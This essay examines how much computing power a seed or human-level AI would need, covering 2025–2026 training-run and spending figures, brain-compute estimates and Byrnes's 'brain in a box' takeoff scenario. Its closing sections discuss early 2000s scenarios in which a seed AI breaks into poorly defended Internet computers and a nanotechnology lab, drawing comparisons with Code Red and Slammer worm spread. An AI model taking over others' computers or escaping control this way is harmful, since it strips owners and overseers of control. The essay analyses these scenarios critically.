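The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks computing power in AI. That is about 55 times as many as the run in the example. At the same chip speed and price, it would take 280 million chip-hours and cost about $550 million. Companies seldom publish their figures, so there may have been larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations used to train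 the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon provides computing power for Anthropic. It has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, and its capital cost is $35 billion. If all its chips could work together without delays, it could complete the example training run in seven hours and Grok 4's in about 17 days. It could then run many copies of either model at once.

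Each of the five leading developers uses more than one data centre. Epoch AI estimated the total computing power available to each in December 2025 for research, training and inference. It measured this power in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed at low-precision arithmetic.

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
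| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, of which perhaps 16 million were installed and running, so others had more than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of it was used to run smaller companies' models or to select what people saw in their social media feeds and advertisements.

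OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more with each watt. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that global capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The writers in 2000 based their dates on Moore's law, which gives growth of 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. The difference comes mostly from buying more chips and designing them specially for AI.

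Training runs have also become longer, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a developer who waits a few months can start with better chips and methods and overtake one who started early. It expects the leading models to reach that limit around 2027. After that, growth would have to come from more chips, at one site or several.

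### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialised cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

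Ownership is also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

Renting lets a company train a leading model without building a data centre, as Yudkowsky had hoped to do, but the company still has to pay for the computing it uses. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as the year before.

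Customers pay for much of this computing. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, August 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. But OpenAI's revenue was not enough to cover its computing bill, even before paying staff. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, even its "optimistic" projections for that year showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion.

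Investors make up the difference. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The money would cover two years of computing at the third quarter's rate of nearly $40 billion a year, or about one year if Anthropic's spending keeps quadrupling.

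Governments have so far planned on a smaller scale. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Each would cost a little over €4 billion on average, compared with $35 billion for the New Carlisle data centre.

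Even the largest companies may not be able to continue like this for long. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of the world's economic output, and noted that it was already using up most of the top spenders' operating profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. If they started with a combined 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years, and from then on could grow little faster than the industry could make chips. Epoch AI thinks that quadrupling every year after that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

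### Did the best models really need so much?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published figures that lower estimates of its own models' training compute. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that most of the recent growth in what models can do came from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods. Some of these Claude models were ahead of every earlier model when they came out. McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs and that some took far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (quoted in IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

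The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used at least five times as many operations as most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $110 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing each day in the third quarter of 2026. The true cost may be several times as high, because chip rents have risen and chips usually work less efficiently in reinforcement learning, but it would still equal only days of Anthropic's computing spending. Nearly all of that spending must go on experiments and on serving customers.

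Vladimir Nesov, who had published his own estimates of Claude's size, commented under backslashN's post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10<sup>26</sup>. He also lowered his earlier guess of about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the mid-sized Opus 4 models. Anthropic believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, so theirs may well have taken more compute.

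Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but much more reinforcement learning, and it scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. Anthropic had to use scores from different test conditions, so small differences mean little, but a 12-point gap is hard to explain that way.

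Anthropic still considers computing power basic to AI research. Its employees need a lot of it to find better methods, but that doesn't settle whether a shortage would hold back an AI doing the same work.

### How quickly methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how many operations it takes to train a model to a given standard, and how fast that number falls. Hernandez and Brown concluded in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the cost of training important kinds of models was falling faster than Moore's law alone would lower it. Their best-known figure is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Later estimates for language models were nearer to a factor of 3 a year, the figure in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

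The most recent of these estimates is higher again. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's place on the scale depends on its training in this way:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computing power, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, in three generations of its Llama series. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth as many operations, since e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> is about 6.

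The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations gave rates of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Their figures also suggest that better methods produced slightly more than half of the progress. The leading models rose by 0.55 units a year on the scale, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and better methods account for 0.297 of that. To supply the rest, training runs would have to grow by a factor of e<sup>0.25/0.168</sup>, or about 4.5, each year, which is close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measured. Kaplan gives methods a larger share, but he was writing a year later about a company that may be unusually efficient.

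### Why the same ability gets cheaper while the best models cost more

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper each year because both methods and chips improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of about 6 a year. Chips do about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Multiplied together, these estimates imply that the cost falls by a factor of about 7.8 a year.

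Despite these savings, a developer who wants the best model of the year has to spend more each year. The number of operations in a leading training run has grown fivefold a year, while the price of an operation has fallen by a factor of 1.3 a year, so the cost of the run has grown about 3.8-fold a year. Methods also improve, so matching next year's run with this year's methods would take 5 × 6 = 30 times as many operations as this year's run. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) calls this efficiency-adjusted number of operations "logical compute", and argues that scaling has come to rely on repeated efficiency gains as well as larger budgets.

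If these rates continued, a model that cost $100 million to train at the frontier would compare with later ones like this:

| Years later | Cost of training a model with the same ability | Cost of training a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $13 million | $380 million |
| 2 | $1.6 million | $1.5 billion |
| 3 | $210,000 | $5.7 billion |

Both columns are uncertain. If methods improved at only the lowest rate in Ho and colleagues' range, the model would still cost about $46 million after three years. The last column assumes the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured, but Anthropic's figures suggest that at least one leading developer has managed with less growth. Epoch AI also finds that inference prices have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of ability.

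On the central estimate, an institute with the $300,000 that Yudkowsky wanted to have in hand could train a model about as good as the leading ones of three years earlier. That might be enough if a seed AI needed only a fixed level of ability. But to reach that level before anyone else, the institute would have to pay what a leading model costs at the time, and it would be competing with companies that spend $300,000 every few minutes.

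A small developer may also have trouble finding methods that make training cheaper. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a new network design saves 10% at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer who could afford to test it only at the smaller scale would have little reason to adopt it.

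## Could human-level AI still run on little hardware?

Today's language models need enormous computers for training, but that only shows what one method requires. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb, and a child learns to talk from far less language than a model reads in training. If researchers could copy whatever makes the brain so efficient, an institute with a few computers in its basement might build a seed AI. A few writers still expect something like this.

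### The brain as an upper limit

Joe Carlsmith made the most detailed recent estimate of the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares several methods, including Moravec's approach of scaling up from the retina. His main method counts the signals between neurons:

1. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 spikes, or electrical pulses, per second. That makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes through synapses every second.
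2. A computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each one, so matching the brain takes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. His range for the main method is ten times as wide as the one from around 2000.

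In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, treated the brain's computation as an upper limit on what a human-level AI needs. He used the lower end of Carlsmith's ranges, counting about one operation per spike, and called 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second a very conservative limit.

Byrnes thought the true figure could be much lower because a program only has to do what the neurons achieve, without imitating the neurons themselves. He compared this to emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduces the console's behaviour almost perfectly needs a 3-gigahertz PC, but less exact programs ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guessed that a similar shortcut might lower the figure for the brain by a factor of 100, though he admitted that he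 gave no justification for that number.

The Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, close to Byrnes's limit. He gave a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. But his estimate is for about three years after people learn how to build such an AI. The first version, which a seed AI project would have to start with, could be far less efficient.

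Memory may be a tighter constraint than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read 100 times a second. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card holds only 24 gigabytes, but Byrnes thinks most memories are dormant at any given moment, so the PC could perhaps keep those in slower storage.

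Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, objected in the comments that graphics cards reach full speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. He estimated that filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and that fetching the connections from memory would take about a hundred cards. At the card's launch price of $1,600, a hundred would cost $160,000, about half of what Yudkowsky had wanted the Singularity Institute to have available. So even on Cannell's figures, a small organisation could afford to run a human-level AI if somebody gave it the program.

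Yudkowsky's later estimate is far lower than either. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably run human-level thought at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if human programmers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, but thought that getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years. He had made a similar distinction about the Mac Plus in 1998.

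Byrnes knew of no written justification for these figures. He doubted a 286 would be enough because it can address only 16 megabytes of memory and is too slow for even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, quotes two broader reasons from Yudkowsky, neither of which leads to a particular number. The first is that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. The second is that the much higher speed of chips, which Yudkowsky had also stressed in 2001, should let them do some tasks one step at a time with less computation.

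### A brain in a box in a basement

Two years later Byrnes extended his argument from running an AI to training one. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", defends much of the old hard-takeoff scenario, in which a small team with little hardware suddenly produces a superintelligence. Byrnes estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagreed with him, because they expected language models to lead gradually to superintelligence.

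Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units and, in his view, starts out as a nearly blank learning system. The instructions for building it fit in the genome and changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks language models lack it and get most of their ability by imitating human text, while their developers compensate with hardware and labour.

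Once somebody finds this core, Byrnes expects an AI to learn everything from scratch on something like one gaming card. He predicts that it will need a thousandth of the operations that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the new method would take 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. He thinks a researcher might use ten H100s in practice. At the speed assumed for earlier examples, they would finish in about six weeks, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $22,000. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this.

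Byrnes also expects the AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years, and possibly within a single training run. Unlike Yudkowsky's seed AI, it would not have to rewrite itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more than extra training. He guesses that the last stage would need between zero and 30 person-years of research, and roughly estimates that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

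One objection is that companies spending billions on AI would already have found such a method. Byrnes replies that the cortex exists, yet nobody knows how it works despite decades of research. Some simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, also came surprisingly late, and he thinks many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover. Other people expect language models to find the new method themselves, as part of a gradual speed-up of research. Byrnes replies that they would be useful tools, in the same category as search engines or programming libraries. Even if they did find it, he is more concerned with what would happen afterwards.

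A commenter named Ryan thought the change would be more gradual. He argued that the first working version of a new method would probably be very inefficient, and that someone would run it on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He thought this could happen even if the method had a simple core, because a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers had still needed years to get them to work so well. He also disputed the comparison with Go, estimating from the training record of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

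Another commenter pointed out that evolution proceeds in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain might therefore depend on 20 separate innovations, and an AI with only some of them might be impressive but expensive, or only as capable as an unskilled person. Byrnes answered that an AI with only some of the innovations would do nothing that language models could not already do, and that researchers would have nearly finished by the time anyone was impressed.

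This reply keeps the sudden jump in his scenario but makes it very hard to check in advance, since the method would look unpromising until shortly before it succeeded. It also leaves Ryan's point about hardware largely unanswered. If an inefficient early version works on a huge cluster, a large company could reach human-level AI first, even if a gaming card would be enough a few years later.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

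Cannell accepts that the brain is a good guide to what an AI needs, but doubts that anyone can do much better. Yudkowsky had argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit at its temperature. Cannell replied that if the brain does 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, each takes 10<sup>-13</sup> joules, and a millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per operation. Erasing information always uses some energy, and Cannell thinks one electronvolt would be too little for an ordinary computer to do the work of a synapse reliably. A "reversible" computer, which avoids erasing information, could in theory use less, but he expects it to be larger, slower or more easily upset by noise.

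If Cannell is right, better hardware will not let minds use vastly less energy than brains do. But energy is a minor expense for an AI of this size. Byrnes calculated that a computer a thousand times less efficient than the brain would still use only $2 of electricity an hour. The number of operations the AI needs matters more, and that number depends on the software.

Cannell thinks there is unlikely to be a far better approach to AI software than neural networks. He argues that evolution went through many designs over hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly arrived at similar ones, and that AI researchers then rediscovered the same solution. He adds that programmers usually exhaust what a given machine can do within a few years. Even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern 3D game engine running on a 1970s Atari console.

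His estimate for training a human-level AI starts from 32 years of brain activity, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. At 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, depending on how one counts the missing connections, that is 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. He raises it to between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> because graphics chips are slow at fetching data. With the chip speed and the $2 hourly price used before, the rival estimates compare like this:

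| Source of the figure | Training operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, for a future method like the brain's | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $22,000 |
| Ryan, for the computation in a human lifetime | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $330,000 |
| Cannell, for human-level AI | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> | $1.1 million to $110 million |
| Grok 4, the largest known training run | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $550 million |

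Experience with language models is closer to Cannell's range. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and they do many kinds of professional work well, though not all. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post noted that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the one most developers use, but not clearly better, as one would expect if researchers were near a limit.

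But Cannell's own numbers leave some room for improvement. In his exchange with Byrnes, he estimated that the language areas of the brain use 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations to learn. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, at least 30 times as many, and trained on almost a thousand times as much text. Cannell attributes the difference to the brain's larger but sparser network, which can learn more from each example. Byrnes thinks the brain also learns in a different way, but nobody can settle this without knowing what the cortex computes.

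### Chess on a 1994 PC

Chess shows how much spare capacity old hardware can have. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong post, Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would have matched Deep Blue's 1997 strength on a 1994 PC with a 100-megahertz Intel 486 processor. By Moravec's rating of Deep Blue, such a PC had less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's computing power. Hippke put the gain from better software over older chess programs in general at about a factor of 100, equivalent to ten years of hardware progress.

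Ordinary desktop computers were powerful enough to run a world-champion chess program three years before IBM beat Kasparov with a special supercomputer. But nobody could write the program at the time, and its developers later had far better computers to work with. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having volunteers' machines play thousands of games. Hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do, which suggests that the result may not carry over to today's AI.

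Chess may also be too easy a task to reveal much about general intelligence. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who remarked that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Christiano thought it conceivable that a brain the size of a crow's, designed for science, would outdo people at science too. Cannell, discussing Go, answered that a board game is such a simple world that a small network can predict everything in it, so a large brain would add nothing. He does not think the same is true of the real world.

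### What fits on a gaming card

Small computers can already run very capable language models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that one RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a model with 32 billion parameters that the Korean company LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of December 2024, scored 75%.

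The real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. Microsoft's small Phi-4 scored 57.5% on the same science test, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%. But GPT-4 was slightly ahead on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, had no newer measurement for gaming cards at the end of October 2026. Its recent comparisons cover downloadable models of any size, and many of the largest do not fit on a gaming card. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, though the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private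 tests, which developers cannot tune for.

These results concern running a finished model. They don't show that somebody with a gaming card could have made it, because many small models owe part of their ability to larger ones. In distillation, developers use a large model to produce answers, often with the reasoning written out, and train a small model to imitate them. The small model therefore benefits from the computation somebody else used to train the large one.

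One model on Epoch AI's list, s1-32B, shows how large the difference can be. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere made it by training Qwen2.5 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 of computing at $2 per GPU-hour. s1-32B scored 59.6% on the science test, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5. But Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and costs $4 million, not counting what Google spent on the model that wrote the answers.

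Byrnes suggests why developers get better results by training a large model and shrinking it than by training a small one from the start. During training, a model needs room for a huge number of possible patterns until there is enough evidence to tell which are false. Most of them are, and a finished copy can leave those out. The same would apply to a future AI that learned like a brain, so the smallest computer able to run it might be too small to train it.

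Developers also make small models better by training them for longer. Epoch AI found that recent downloadable models had learned from 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 scaling laws recommend. A model small enough for a gaming card can therefore take a lot of computing power to train.

### Do better methods help small projects?

A small project might still catch up if better methods kept reducing the computation needed for training. The sixfold yearly gain in efficiency is an estimate for leading models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Followers have an advantage over the first developer because they can learn from published methods and from the leading models' answers.

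In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether better methods reduce computation by as large a factor in small training runs as in large ones. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard for language before 2017. Adding published estimates for innovations that Gundlach and colleagues could not test brought the total to about 76 times.

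They then trained networks of different sizes and found that much of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352. Dividing computation better between parameters and text, which also matters more in large runs, added a 3.7-fold gain. With the smaller improvements, the total was about 3,360, still short of 22,000. But for a small run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of only 20, less than the 32 that Moore's law would give in ten years.

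The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 depends on a long extrapolation. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. DeepSeek-V3, a full-sized model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, offers some further evidence. According to Epoch AI, its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but the innovations that helped most worked best at scale. At $2 per chip-hour, even this unusually economical run would cost over $5 million.

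Byrnes cited the difference between LSTMs and transformers as a reason to expect a new method to follow its own scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues partly support him, since a single design change produced most of the gain they could explain. But the transformer's advantage was smallest in small training runs, the only kind a researcher with little hardware could have done. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress. Byrnes's scenario needs a method that is already far better at small scale. In an update to *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a brain-like AI would not depend on large amounts of data and computing power as language models do. The brain is still the only known system that learns so much with so little computation.

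## Why would a seed AI take over other people's computers?

People on the mailing lists had two ideas of how a seed AI would come to use other people's computers on the Internet. Owners might lend or rent their computers to a project run by people, or the AI might break in and use them without permission. The two are easy to confuse because both end with a seed AI running on a planetary network, but the first depends on public goodwill and the second on how badly people protect their computers.

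### Borrowed computers

Yudkowsky originally planned to run a seed AI on borrowed computer time. In October 1999, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the timetable he hoped for. The Singularity Institute, which did not exist yet, would start a monthly custom called Planetary Computing Day, when people would donate all the planet's spare processor time to a charity on the eighth of the month. The Institute would ask for the January 2008 donation and use it to run the AI. At 9 a.m. Eastern time the AI would get past its last bottleneck and start rewriting itself. An hour later it would take control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, and the singularity would follow at 2 p.m.

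The owners would have agreed to lend their computers without knowing what they would be used for. The Institute would announce only that it was testing an AI, and the announcement would contain "a lot of technobabble" but never the word "Singularity".

A few weeks earlier, in an August reply to Leitl, Yudkowsky had written that everything would be over before anyone had time to panic, given a planetary computing network, some open-source seed AI code and a laboratory with poor Internet security at the nanotechnology company Zyvex. People might provide the network willingly, but the AI would have to break into the laboratory.

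Bryan Moss, who read the October timetable, doubted that people would give their processor time away. He expected someone to have created a market for it by 2007, and thought a person who could put the money towards a mortgage was unlikely to donate to the Singularity Institute. According to the Foresight Institute's *Coarse-Grained Agoric Computing*, the Australian company ProcessTree Network already planned to pay part of people's Internet bills if they ran a program like SETI@home's.

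Yudkowsky agreed with Moss and suggested some alternatives. For example, people might use their spare processor time to improve AI programs on their own computers, and the programs could swap code over the Internet. This became the "Planetary AI Pool" in *The Plan to Singularity*, where word processors would share tricks learned from their users. Yudkowsky thought people might prefer this to renting out their computers if renting paid only a couple of dollars a month. But he did not expect such a pool to become a superintelligence, because each program would still be only as intelligent as one computer allowed.

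He announced the plan's release on 1 January 2000, in *SITE* (2000). By then he had dropped the idea of running the final program across the Internet. He feared public and government opposition, had decided that too much could go wrong, and had thrown out large, polished parts of an earlier draft. Running the program on a rented supercomputer would need the consent of only a few people, and he hoped that they would "either believe or turn a blind eye". He still wanted Singularitarians to promote encryption in case they needed distributed computing after all.

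Yudkowsky thought that announcing that volunteers' computers were running a seed AI might get the project banned. This risk was probably a bigger obstacle than finding volunteers. SETI@home attracted millions of them without paying anyone, but its organisers could say openly what the computers were doing.

### "Poorly defended" computing power

In May 2001 Spike Jones asked on Extropians whether the world had enough computers for a fast takeoff if somebody created a seed AI that year. Yudkowsky answered that the Internet had enough computing power "right now" for "transhumanity". He added that Leitl and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, preferred to call it "poorly defended" computing power, which implies that the AI would break into other people's computers.

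Yudkowsky expected the AI to need these computers for only a few days. It would use them to work out how proteins fold, then design proteins that could build molecular machines. Companies already made DNA to order and could turn it into protein. He thought the AI could have working nanotechnology in three or four days, including FedEx delivery, or in one or two if it could spend millions of dollars without raising suspicion. It could then build much better computers of its own. He described this scenario as slightly but not extremely optimistic, and used it to argue that a takeoff would be fast if it happened at all.

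The part about proteins now looks too simple. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape in 2020, but nobody has built molecular nanotechnology of this kind in the six years since. Designing a useful machine out of proteins is a different problem from predicting how one protein will fold, although a superintelligence might solve both. If the AI needed months for this step, it would have to keep control of the stolen computers for that long, while their owners noticed them running slowly.

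### Programs that spread, in fiction and in fact

Novelists had described something similar long before. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program that breaks into computers over telephone lines. He gives it something like a hunger for more memory and a fear of being noticed. It becomes intelligent as it spreads to mainframes across North America. The villain of Vinge's *True Names* (1981) is a security program that a government research project left running by mistake. It passes for a human hacker but takes a long time to answer messages because it lacks the computing power to imitate a person in real time.

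Real worms had no intelligence, but some spread very quickly. Robert Morris, a student, released the first famous one in November 1988. It infected an estimated 10% of the computers on the Internet, according to a post in the July 2001 discussion *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*. The Internet was still small, so that was only about 6,000 computers.

Code Red infected far more computers. CAIDA (2001), a research group in San Diego that measures Internet traffic, counted more than 359,000 infections in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. At its peak, the worm infected over 2,000 new computers a minute. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was smaller but much faster. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers in total, and reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers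 within ten minutes, even though its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed its spread.

These worms support part of what Yudkowsky wrote by showing that a program could take over hundreds of thousands of computers before most of their owners knew. But Code Red and Slammer each relied on a flaw in one Microsoft product, so each could infect only computers that ran that product. An AI that was good at understanding code, as Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to be, might find many such flaws.

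The AI would also be much larger than a worm. Slammer was 376 bytes long. If a seed AI took up 100 megabytes, a home computer with a 56-kilobit modem would need about four hours to download it. Offices and universities had faster connections, so copying the AI there would be quicker, but they were also more likely to have someone looking after the network.

### How many computers would it have needed?

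Bradbury answered Yudkowsky two days later, on 27 May 2001, with some arithmetic:

1. A human mind runs at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second or more.
2. The world has about 10<sup>10</sup> computers, and each does about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second, for a total of 10<sup>19</sup>.
3. Dividing 10<sup>19</sup> by 10<sup>16</sup> gives 1,000, so the AI would need one computer in every thousand to match one human.

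Bradbury doubted that the AI could get even that many. Each computer would have to be connected to the Internet and vulnerable, and he believed that most were behind firewalls, which block unwanted connections. Somebody had once broken into his computers, and he had since put several behind a firewall. He thought most companies paid far more attention to security than he did.

Bradbury's figure of ten billion computers was much too high, at more than one for every person alive in 2001. Computerworld's *Internet host numbers top 72 million* (2000) reported a survey count of 72.4 million Internet hosts, or computers with their own registered address, at the end of 1999. InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* reported that the same survey found 51.3% growth between 2000 and 2001. That makes about 110 million hosts in January 2001, roughly a hundredth of Bradbury's figure.

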